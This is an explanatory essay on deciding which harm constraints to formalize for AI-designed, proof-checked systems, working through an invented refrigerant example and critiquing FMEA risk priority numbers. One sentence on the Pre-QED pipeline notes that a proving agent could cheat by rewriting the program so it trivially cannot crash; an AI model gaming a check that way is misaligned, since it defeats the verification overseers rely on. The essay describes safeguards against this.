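# Choosing which harm constraints to formalize when AI designs are checked by proof

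## Proof-checked designs and the choice of what to specify

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, usually a program or a chip, behaves as its formal specification requires. The specification states the conditions the design must meet in mathematical terms, so that a program can check a proof that the design meets them. The method can also apply to anything else whose behaviour a team can model mathematically, which in principle includes a molecule.

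For decades, the proofs took most of the work. Engineers spent about twenty person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and few projects could spare that much labor. Language models have reduced the labor required. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a researcher's account of two decades in software verification and testing, dates the step change to the frontier models of late 2025, which could write substantial proofs in the languages that proof checkers accept.

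Even when proofs are easier to produce, someone has to decide which conditions go into the specification, and each condition takes work to state precisely and prove. If the conditions are meant to exclude harms, a team that suspects more harms than it has time to formalize must choose which ones to cover.

### From objective to accepted proof

The arrangement has four steps.

1. A person writes down an objective (what the design should do well) and a set of constraints (what it must never do), both in a formal language.
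2. An AI searches for a design that scores well on the objective and meets every constraint.
3. The AI returns the design together with a proof that the constraints hold.
4. A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a fixed logic, accepts or rejects the proof. After a rejection the AI tries again.

Nobody needs to trust the AI in steps 2 and 3. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so a model that guesses wrongly nine times out of ten is still useful. As Donaldson points out, its mistakes can waste time and computing power but cannot get a false proof past a working checker. The proof also only has to show that the design is permitted, not that it is the best one available.

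Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large working example from October 2026, in which the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. The pipeline, described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), starts from a fuzz harness, a short test program that developers already use to feed random bytes into a library. It compiles the library and harness into one executable and mechanically produces a theorem stating that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, this program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion. Claude then writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq's checker examines it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program. An agent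 could cheat by rewriting the program so that it trivially cannot crash, so the pipeline penalizes patches and logs them for audit.

The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to read them. They have to trust a much shorter list of things: that the theorem states the right thing, that the mathematical model of the processor and operating system matches real machines, and that the checker and the computer it runs on work. Only the first depends on somebody having thought of the right condition.

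### Why acceptance gives no information about an unmentioned harm

Suppose a design can satisfy every constraint in a specification, C₁ to Cₖ, and still cause some harm H. Other designs that satisfy the specification may not cause H. Valid proofs exist for both kinds of design, and the checker accepts them. The checker's verdict therefore doesn't change the probability of H that a team assigned to designs that meet the constraints.

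Lim and colleagues built a small software example of this. A library lets clients open a buffer, read bytes from it and close it. The read operation should never copy more bytes than remain in the buffer, but it mistakenly limits each request to the buffer's total capacity. The fuzz harness opens a buffer, reads once and closes it. On a first read the whole buffer remains, so the two limits are equal, the mistake has no effect, and the theorem is true. If a client reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer, which the library's rules allow, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The theorem covers only the first read, so its proof is correct despite the bug.

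As a remedy, they propose a wider specification, a harness that admits every legal sequence of calls, so that a theorem about the harness covers every well-behaved client. They released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. These theorems are harder to prove, even for an AI, because the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and about all the state the library keeps between calls.

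A specification can also contain a condition that is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that write verified security software, reports such a defect in an encoder for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM, where the formal specification did not match the published standard. The paper ranks these mismatches as the largest remaining risk, and credits standard test data, interoperability and human review with catching errors that the proofs missed. Unlike FrodoKEM, a list of suspected harms has no published standard to check it against, so a missing entry leaves no visible sign.

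This worry predates AI-written proofs. Rozier, in *Specification* (2016), asked how engineers could know when they had finished extracting specifications for an aircraft or spacecraft, and judged the question largely open. Some tools can check a specification for internal faults, such as two requirements that contradict each other, or a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow" in a system where A never happens. Tools can also measure how much of a modelled system's behaviour the requirements cover. But they only examine what somebody has already written down, so they will not reveal a harm that is missing from both the requirements and the model. Metz, reporting on the new verification companies for *The New York Times* in 2026, similarly writes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

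### World model, safety specification, verifier

A specification for a refrigerant has to cover the air and people's bodies, because that is where the harms happen, whereas a program's specification can often be limited to what happens inside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a three-part framework for guarantees about effects on the outside world.

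The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of human-written code, so a person can understand it without understanding the design or its proof. In one proposed example, which is close to chemical design, an AI screens DNA and protein sequences before synthesis. The specification rules out any sequence that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

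The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 0.90.

The world model also limits what anyone can specify. Nobody can write "leaves no long-lived residue" as a formal constraint until the model contains the reactions that produce residues. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't apply to harms that the specification omits, so a team can leave out both a harm and the chemistry behind it in a single oversight.

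"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write conditions by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 6, they write conditions by hand for comprehensive properties, which takes substantial effort. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context, so no one would have to choose what to specify, but a team with a deadline works far below that level.

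The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme that follows this general plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme now puts more of its money into tools for AI-written formal proofs and has made cybersecurity its first field of application. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up, and the thesis sets aside a strand of work to help people write and audit specifications.

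### Harm coupling and the decision

A team can't safely ignore a harm just because it is rare among possible designs. The AI picks a design that scores well, not a random one, and high-scoring designs may be more likely to cause the harm. Harm coupling means that designs that score better on the stated objective also tend to cause more of a given harm. Formally, if u(x) is the score of design x, harm H is coupled to the objective when the probability that x has H, given that u(x) is at least t, rises as the threshold t rises.

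Coupling usually has a physical cause. A molecule that survives years inside a compressor may also survive years in the atmosphere, as chlorofluorocarbons did, so a search that rewards durability also selects for persistence. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, in which an easily measured stand-in for harm can track real harm well across ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the stand-in. Goodhart's law concerns a constraint that fits the harm too loosely, whereas coupling can occur without any constraint. In both cases, the relevant probability of harm is that of the design the search will choose, which can be far higher than the rate among designs in general.

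The decision can now have a formal statement. A team suspects n harms. For each harm i it has a candidate constraint, a condition that would exclude the harm and that nobody has yet formalized, at a cost of cᵢ weeks of specialist work. The budget is B weeks. If the team formalizes a set S of the constraints, the AI returns some design x(S). The team wants the set S that makes the expected loss

R(S) = Σ pᵢ(S) × qᵢ × Lᵢ (summed over all n harms)

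as small as possible, subject to the costs in S adding up to no more than B. Here pᵢ(S) is the chance that x(S) has harm i, qᵢ is the chance that later checks such as laboratory tests miss it, and Lᵢ is the loss if the harm reaches use.

Two assumptions make this much simpler. The first is that each constraint in S is faithful, meaning that it excludes the harm it was written to exclude, so pᵢ(S) is zero for every harm in S. The second is that adding a constraint doesn't change the probability of the other harms, so pᵢ(S) is a fixed number pᵢ for every harm outside S. Then R(S) is the sum of p × q × L over the harms left out. Each product is the expected avoidable loss from one harm, and the team should choose the set within its budget that removes the largest total loss. The second assumption is less likely to hold, since a search that can no longer use one harmful route to a high score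 may well take another.

A third assumption in adding up the products is that each discovery leads to the repair of that one harm only. But if a laboratory finds that a refrigerant burns too easily and the firm abandons it, abandoning it also prevents every other harm it would have caused. The sum may therefore overstate the total somewhat.

### A refrigerant with five suspected harms

Suppose a team asks an AI for an efficient refrigerant and suspects five harms. All the numbers below, including the units of loss, are invented to show the arithmetic. The values of p describe the design the AI would return without any of the five constraints.

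| Suspected harm | p (design has it) | q (later checks miss it) | L (loss if it reaches use) | p × q × L | c (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1000 | 30 | 1 |
| Warming | 0.6 | 0.2 | 400 | 48 | 6 |
| Flammability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Chronic toxicity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100 | 32 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 200 | 35 |

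In the first row, the AI's refrigerant has a 30% chance of depleting ozone, and later checks have a 10% chance of missing this, so the harm reaches use with probability 0.03. Multiplying this by a loss of 1000 gives an expected loss of 30.

The persistent breakdown product, which forms from the refrigerant and stays in the environment, has the smallest loss of the five harms, a tenth of the loss from ozone depletion. But its expected avoidable loss is 32, slightly higher than that of ozone depletion, mostly because later checks would miss it four times out of five. Ranking the two by severity would therefore wrongly put ozone depletion first.

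The team needs 35 weeks to formalize every constraint, and with less time it has to leave something out. Chronic toxicity is the difficult one to decide on, because it accounts for 40% of the expected loss and 57% of the work.

### Why one constraint takes a week and another takes twenty

For ozone, the team can write "contains no chlorine or bromine". This is a short structural test in which the proof checks each atom in the molecule and shows that none is either element. The only world model it needs is a list of atoms. The team relies on atmospheric chemistry, outside the proof, for the claim that these are the two elements to worry about, and whether the constraint is faithful depends on that claim. The test is also stricter than necessary, because it excludes some chlorinated molecules that break down too low in the atmosphere to do the ozone layer much damage. Dalrymple and colleagues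 call such conditions conservative, meaning that they are intended to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. A conservative constraint is easier to formalize, but it rules out some designs that would have been acceptable.

The constraints in the middle rows require a model that covers more of the world. Whether a molecule meets a limit on warming depends on how strongly it absorbs infrared radiation and how long it stays in the air. Flammability depends on the mixture with air, the temperature and the source of ignition. To exclude a persistent breakdown product, the team has to write down the reactions the molecule can undergo outdoors and show that none leads to a long-lived compound.

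Chronic toxicity has no agreed formal model. It covers damage from small exposures over years, in different organs and by different mechanisms, and no accepted set of equations links a molecule's structure to all of those outcomes. Most of the twenty weeks would go into building and defending a model before anyone proved a theorem. A proxy such as "does not bind to any protein on this list" is far easier to state, but it is open to Goodhart's law, because an AI searching a large space of molecules may find toxic ones that bind to something else.

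Verification practitioners recognize this divide. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven of the 29 said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them.

### Methods from neighbouring fields

No published procedure seems to cover the whole process of turning a list of suspected harms and a budget into a set of constraints, and practitioners mostly use judgement. In the same interviews, 22 of 29 named criticality as a key criterion for when verification is worth doing. This helps in choosing a system or component to verify, but does not settle which of its properties to prove first. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) reports that users rarely specify every property, because writing and proving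 specifications is slow and difficult, so they weigh the time and effort against the benefit for each one. For self-driving cars, *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) also notes that formal proof may be worthwhile for only some of a system's requirements.

*Dependability-Explicit Engineering with Event-B* (2012) combines formal proof with failure mode and effects analysis, the reliability engineer's systematic list of how each part can fail and what follows. Developers can then prove that safety conditions still hold when the listed failures occur. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), from decision analysis, addresses what an AI planner should ask when it does not fully know its user's preferences. With the most selective method, the planner asked nothing about most situations and up to eight questions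 about each of a few that mattered a lot, and it reached a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions. A team deciding which suspected harm to investigate first faces a similar problem, with laboratory work in place of questions.

The other methods also have to be borrowed. Requirements engineering has ways of ranking requirements against a budget, and proof engineering has measurements of how much effort proofs take. Reliability engineering already has a score. In the standard procedure, as *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes it, engineers rate each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. These correspond to L, p and q, but are ratings rather than losses and probabilities.

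## Scoring suspected harms with risk priority numbers

Those three ratings come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace and car makers used long before hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. A team picks a risky process, brings together people from the professions involved and draws a flowchart, which it uses to list possible failures with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure and recommends actions. Severity, occurrence and detection are each rated from 1 to 10, so their product, the risk priority number (RPN), runs from 1 to 1,000. The team deals with the failures with the highest RPNs first.

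The team records all this in a worksheet with one row per failure. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), staff at a Finnish children's hospital filled in such worksheets for eight processes. For each failure, they noted its causes and effects, existing controls, the three ratings and their product, a corrective action and the person responsible for that action.

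For a design that comes with a proof, each row can hold one suspected harm. The existing controls are then the checks that will follow the proof, and the corrective action is the candidate constraint. The row for the persistent breakdown product might look like this, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The refrigerant turns into a compound that stays in the environment for decades |
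| Cause | The search rewards stable molecules, and a stable fragment outlasts the rest |
| Effect | The compound builds up in lakes and drinking water |
| Existing controls | Laboratory tests of the refrigerant, which mostly miss what it turns into |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 4, 5, 9 |
| RPN | 180 |
| Action | Formalize a constraint that no outdoor reaction leads to a long-lived compound |

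### Translating the three ratings

Severity carries over easily, while occurrence needs more care. A car maker can often estimate occurrence from warranty records, but a molecule that doesn't exist yet has no failure record, and harm coupling makes the rate among known molecules a poor guide.

The detection scale runs the opposite way from its name. A 10 means that later checks will almost certainly miss the harm.

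A common occurrence scale gives a 9 to failures that happen one time in three, an 8 to one in eight, and a 1 to fewer than one in 1.5 million. This suits mass-produced parts, but the refrigerant's five suspected harms all have probabilities of at least 0.2, so they would all fall in the top three ratings. The example therefore rates both occurrence and detection by multiplying the probability by ten and adding one, so a p of 0.4 becomes a 5 and a q of 0.8 becomes a 9. The severity ratings are rougher judgements, and they rise much more slowly than the losses.

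| Suspected harm | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Expected avoidable loss | RPN with 3 added to occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | 30 | 126 |
| Warming | 7 | 7 | 3 | 147 | 48 | 210 |
| Flammability | 6 | 6 | 2 | 72 | 10 | 108 |
| Chronic toxicity | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 | 80 | 324 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 4 | 5 | 9 | 180 | 32 | 288 |

The breakdown product has the highest risk priority number, 180, although its expected loss is only the third largest. Chronic toxicity ranks second, but its expected loss is two and a half times as high. Ozone depletion and flammability tie at 72, although the expected loss from ozone depletion is three times that from flammability.

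Most of the distortion comes from the severity ratings, which understate how much the harms differ in damage. Chronic toxicity would do eight times as much damage as the breakdown product, but its severity rating is only 2.25 times as high. Ozone depletion has five times the loss of flammability, but its severity rating is only 1.5 times as high. The two tie because flammability's occurrence rating is 1.5 times as high as ozone depletion's, which cancels the difference in severity ratings.

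### Why the product has no fixed meaning

A better severity scale would fix this example, but not the more basic problem that the ratings are ordinal. They rank harms without fixing the distances between them, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Any relabelling that keeps the order therefore carries the same information.

Suppose the team adds 3 to every occurrence rating. The harms stay in the same order of likelihood, and every rating still fits between 1 and 10. But the RPN ranking changes, because it depends on which numbers are used to label the levels of likelihood. As the last column of the table shows, chronic toxicity now has the highest RPN, and the two harms that tied at 72 now score 126 and 108.

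Bowles (2003), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, judged the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl and colleagues summarize the objections. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 distinct products, so 88% of the scale is empty. For example, no multiple of 11 can occur, and lowering one rating by a single point drops the maximum score from 1,000 to 900. The values 60, 72 and 120 each arise from 24 different combinations. A harm that is severe, likely and certain to be caught (9, 8, 1) scores 72, and so does one that is trivial, likely and very hard to catch (1, 8, 9).

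The effect of a one-point change can also vary greatly depending on which rating changes. Raising the severity of chronic toxicity from 9 to 10 increases its RPN by 18, which ties it with the breakdown product. Raising its occurrence from 3 to 4 instead increases the RPN by 54, to 216, which puts chronic toxicity clearly in the lead. Bowles also objects that RPNs generally aren't comparable unless somebody supplies costs that relate a point on one scale to a point on another.

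Risk matrices, grids that assign a category such as "high" to each pairing of likelihood and severity, have similar faults. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses Cox's example of a US military standard applied to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, so their ratings differ only by severity, and the ten-pound leak is rated "high" while the other is rated "medium". But the leak rated "medium" spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much fuel as the other.

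Cox also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can rank them worse than chance would. The refrigerant fits this pattern, since its two most damaging harms, ozone depletion and chronic toxicity, are also the two least likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested this concern on real data about infections from tainted blood transfusions, where the more severe infections also tend to be rarer. They found that the problem occurs but is limited in practice, and advised using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

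### Repairs and replacements

In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, responded by replacing multiplication with an Action Priority table in a joint handbook. The table assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 10, 6 and 2 produce an RPN of 120, as do ratings of 2, 6 and 10, but the table gives the first combination high priority and the second low. Looking up a combination requires no assumption about the distance between a 4 and an 8.

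The table needs scales like the ones it was designed for. With the current refrigerant ratings, ozone depletion and warming get high priority, while chronic toxicity, which has the largest expected loss, gets only medium. In the table, an occurrence rating of 3 means a rare fault, but here it means a probability of 0.2. If the team uses the automotive occurrence scale instead, flammability gets medium priority and the other four harms get high. Flammability does have the smallest expected loss, but a team with time for two constraints still has to choose among the other four harms.

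The international standard for the method, IEC 60812:2018, keeps the RPN and adds alternative ways to calculate it, as well as a method based on a criticality matrix. Logarithmic scales are one way to repair the arithmetic. If each extra point on all three scales stands for a doubling, adding the ratings does what multiplying them was supposed to do. With ratings rounded to whole points, the refrigerant sums are 7 for chronic toxicity, 6 for both warming and the breakdown product, 5 for ozone depletion and 4 for flammability. This order is right apart from the tie. Rounding can still shift each rating by up to half a point, and therefore the sum by up to 1.5 points, or nearly a factor of three in expected loss.

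Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, ranked failures directly from the qualitative ratings, without converting them into numbers. This avoids the invalid multiplication of ratings, but it can't recover the size of a loss if the raters never recorded it.

The simplest alternative is to write down probabilities and losses and multiply them. One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* still advises against qualitative ranking, because it can reverse the true order of the risks and hide differences of several orders of magnitude. The note acknowledges the usual case for qualitative ranking, which is that it is simpler, more transparent and needs less data, so people are more likely to use it in a crisis.

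An occurrence rating is also a guess about a probability, but it is vaguer than a number such as 0.2, which the team can try to check. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* shows how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate occurrence and detection from its own quality-control measurements instead of relying on expert consensus. A refrigerant team could run the search several times without a constraint and count how many of the returned designs have the harm. It could estimate q by putting compounds known to have the harm through the planned tests and counting the misses. The team would still have to use judgement to estimate the losses.

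Estimating probabilities as ranges also shows how uncertain the ranking is. If the probability of chronic toxicity is between 0.05 and 0.4, its expected loss is between 20 and 160, so it may be the largest of the five or only the fourth largest. Its RPN of 162 doesn't show this uncertainty.

### Whether two teams would agree

These repairs help little if another team would have rated the same harms differently. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether teams agree by having two groups of seven analyse the same process in parallel. The participants included doctors, nurses and pharmacists from two hospitals in one English National Health Service trust. They analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each group met four times for 90 minutes, with the same ground rules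 and the same start and end points, and agreed its scores by consensus.

Each group listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and none of those 17 received the same RPN from both groups. Their RPNs totaled 1,165 in the first group and 4,518 in the second. For instance, giving the drug to the wrong patient scored 12 in one group and 168 in the other. The severity and detection ratings differed significantly between the groups, but the difference in occurrence ratings was just short of significant (p = 0.069).

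The two groups' top-five lists had no failure in common, which would not have happened if one group had only scored everything higher. A fixed cut-off would have made the disagreement worse. At an RPN of 168, the first group would have acted on three failures and the second on 34. Shebl suggests that membership played a part, since the second group had four pharmacists and the first included a laboratory manager. Dropping the detection rating did not remove the difference. The study compared only one pair of groups, so it can't show how large such gaps usually are.

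Shebl and colleagues then compared the results with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 matched failures that the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which both groups had missed. The groups also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This difference is weak evidence against the groups, because reporting systems catch few incidents. In one comparison, such systems detected only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patient records. The groups' failure to list omitted doses is stronger evidence against them, and changing the scoring rule would not fix it, because only listed failures are scored.

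Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, used the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, to measure agreement on each type of rating. Three medical physicists scored 96 possible failures in a cancer treatment, and three radiation therapists scored 47 of them. Across the seven stages of the process, agreement among the physicists ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 for severity, but from 0.46 to 0.95 for the risk priority number. For the treatment stage, adding the therapists' scores cut agreement on occurrence from 0.80 to 0.46 and on detection from 0.89 to 0.30.

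This matters for the refrigerant, because the breakdown product ranks first because of its detection rating of 9, and the chemists who design molecules may disagree widely with the people who run the safety tests about what the tests will catch. But some disagreement may reflect real differences in local practice. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* found that two hospitals performing the same radiation procedure on the same equipment shared only six of their top 20 failures, and attributed this mainly to operational details.

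Practitioners have not agreed on a cut-off either. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of work in children's hospitals, lists studies that set the limit for high risk at 65, 150 and 212.5. These limits differed partly because the studies used different scales. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, from September 2026, used a cut-off of 100 to keep the number of failures manageable. Its two physicists scored independently at first, but the study did not record how much their scores differed.

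The analysis also takes time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports an estimate from published hospital studies that it takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. At 40 hours a week, this is 2.4 weeks of work, more than twice what the refrigerant team needs to formalize the ozone constraint. The Finnish teams, which had three to six members and used scales of four or five points, took less time, spending two to four hours on each process. Even so, when a constraint takes only a few days to write, debating its score may be a poor use of time.

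### AI systems as subjects and as analysts

Engineers have begun to apply FMEA to AI systems. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes it among the methods that builders of language-model systems could borrow from older safety fields. A fuller example is the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool that automatically outlines organs and tumours and plans radiotherapy. In an earlier analysis, experts found 290 possible failures in the tool's workflow, 126 of them specific to automation.

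In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models could find failures that the experts had missed. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers each prompted one of four models in their own way. The models produced 190 candidates, and 79 new failures remained after the team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions. The highest-scoring one (8, 5, 9, for an RPN of 360) was that staff skip the manual quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, although their own procedures guard against it.

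The models were less useful for scoring. The experts rescored all 79 failures without reviewing the models' ratings, and the averages differed widely:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 110 |
| Experts | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 36 |

Part of the gap comes from the procedure, because the team kept the highest RPN when several models proposed the same failure with different scores. Still, the result is consistent with a 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, which concludes that language models speed up drafting worksheets but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people need to validate the ratings.

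In software security, severity ratings can be checked against outside ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a 2026 review by the security company Echo of flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. For 27 flaws with official vulnerability identifiers, Echo compared the model's severity ratings with those of independent scorers and the software's maintainers.

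| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Outside ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's rating was higher in 13 of those. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. In the workflow program Temporal Server, the model rated a flaw critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential and could reach only workflows they already knew about. The source code did not contain enough information about how people deploy the program. A chemical structure has the same limitation, because the harm from a refrigerant depends partly on how much leaks, where it leaks, and who is nearby.

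Selection probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when it sends reports to maintainers. Flaws that the model or a reviewer rated highly are therefore overrepresented among those published. Any list chosen for high ratings, such as the top few harms on a team's own worksheet, will contain a larger share of overestimates than the full set. Anthropic's public ledger records separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside security firm and the maintainer. By November 2, 2026, it covered 230 official vulnerability records, enough for a much larger comparison.

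A team can't correct for this just by lowering every AI rating, because some may already be too low. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) examined 1,600 diagnoses that language models wrote from monitoring data. Of the 113 diagnoses with the weakest support, 99 reported low or medium severity despite an elevated anomaly score. The order of the ratings can be wrong too. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's severity ratings for colour errors and age errors differed by 20 points, while those from GPT-4o, an older model, differed by only two. Subtracting the same amount from both of GPT-4o's ratings would leave them two points apart.

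Even an accurate RPN leaves out how much work the constraint takes, so the scores don't reflect that excluding ozone depletion takes one week and excluding chronic toxicity takes twenty. It also scores each harm separately, although one constraint may change how likely the other harms are. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated, working down a priority list conflicts with choosing the best set of measures.

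## What one more constraint costs to formalize and prove

The refrigerant team's estimates, from one week for ozone depletion to twenty for chronic toxicity, each cover five kinds of work. The team has to model the relevant piece of the world, write the constraint in the terms of that model, check that the constraint means what the team intended, prove that the design meets it, and repair the proof when the design changes. The 35 weeks might divide like this, again with invented numbers:

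| Constraint | Model | Write | Check meaning | Prove | Repair | Total (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Warming | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Flammability | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chronic toxicity | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 2.7 | 5 | 6.45 | 2.85 | 35 |

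The ozone constraint takes a week, and the team spends half of it checking, because they have to ask atmospheric chemists whether excluding chlorine and bromine is enough. Chronic toxicity takes two-thirds of all the modelling time.

A NASA project shows what the first three kinds of work involve. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes how four verification experts, a software engineer and an aerospace engineer spent several person-months checking the autopilot of a simulated airliner. They derived 20 properties from 88 requirements. One requirement was that the autopilot be able to climb at a defined rate, "to be limited by minimum and maximum engine performance". This could mean that the autopilot must always respond to a climb command, with the engines capping the rate, or that it need only respond when the engines can deliver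 the commanded rate. The domain expert had to choose between these readings and chose the first.

Next, the team had to express "climb" in terms of the model, which contained sensors and commands but did not describe how the aircraft moves. They wrote the property as a requirement that the autopilot send a command in the right direction, and assumed that the aircraft would then climb. All but eight of the requirements needed assumptions about physics, which experts confirmed but nobody proved. The team couldn't formalize three requirements because they concerned parts that the model lacked, such as the spoilers on the wings.

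A proof can need repair even if the design stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) returned to memory-handling code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer prove it. Ochem, an executive at the verification-tool company AdaCore, expected the repair to take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. The refrigerant team would have similar work to do if it added a stabilizer to the fluid, because the old proof would not cover the mixture.

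### The chance that a proof attempt fails

Let m, w and v be the costs of modelling, writing and checking, r the cost of repairs, a the cost of one proof attempt and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the team continues until one works, it needs 1/s attempts on average. The expected cost of the constraint is then

c = m + w + v + a/s + r

For chronic toxicity, the table uses a = 1.5 weeks and s = 0.5, so proving takes an expected 3 weeks.

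A team could also decide to give up after k attempts. It then ends up with a proof with probability P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, and the expected cost is

c = m + w + v + P × (a/s + r)

The expected loss removed also falls, from p × q × L to P × p × q × L, because a constraint without a proof provides no guarantee. With a limit of two attempts, P, the chance of proving the toxicity constraint, is 75%. The limit reduces the expected time by about a twentieth, from 20 weeks to 18.9, but it reduces the expected loss removed by a quarter, from 80 to 60. The time saved is small because 15.5 weeks pass before the first attempt starts.

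The argument for persisting holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Every attempt will fail if the model lacks a fact that the proof needs, or if no efficient refrigerant meets the constraint. A failed proof can also reveal a flaw in the constraint, which the team must then rewrite and recheck. It therefore makes sense to try a rough proof on a familiar compound before most of the modelling budget is spent.

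### What seL4 cost

The best data on proof effort come from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the first proof took about 20 person-years over four calendar years. It had more than 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to over 600,000 lines as the team added security properties and support for new hardware.

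The figure of 20 person-years includes work that a later project could reuse. According to microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on an operating-systems research blog, nine of those person-years went largely into general proof libraries, such as one for arithmetic on fixed-size machine words. That leaves 11 person-years for seL4 itself. The post also puts the hand-written proof at 165,000 lines, excluding the program-generated lines counted in the usual total.

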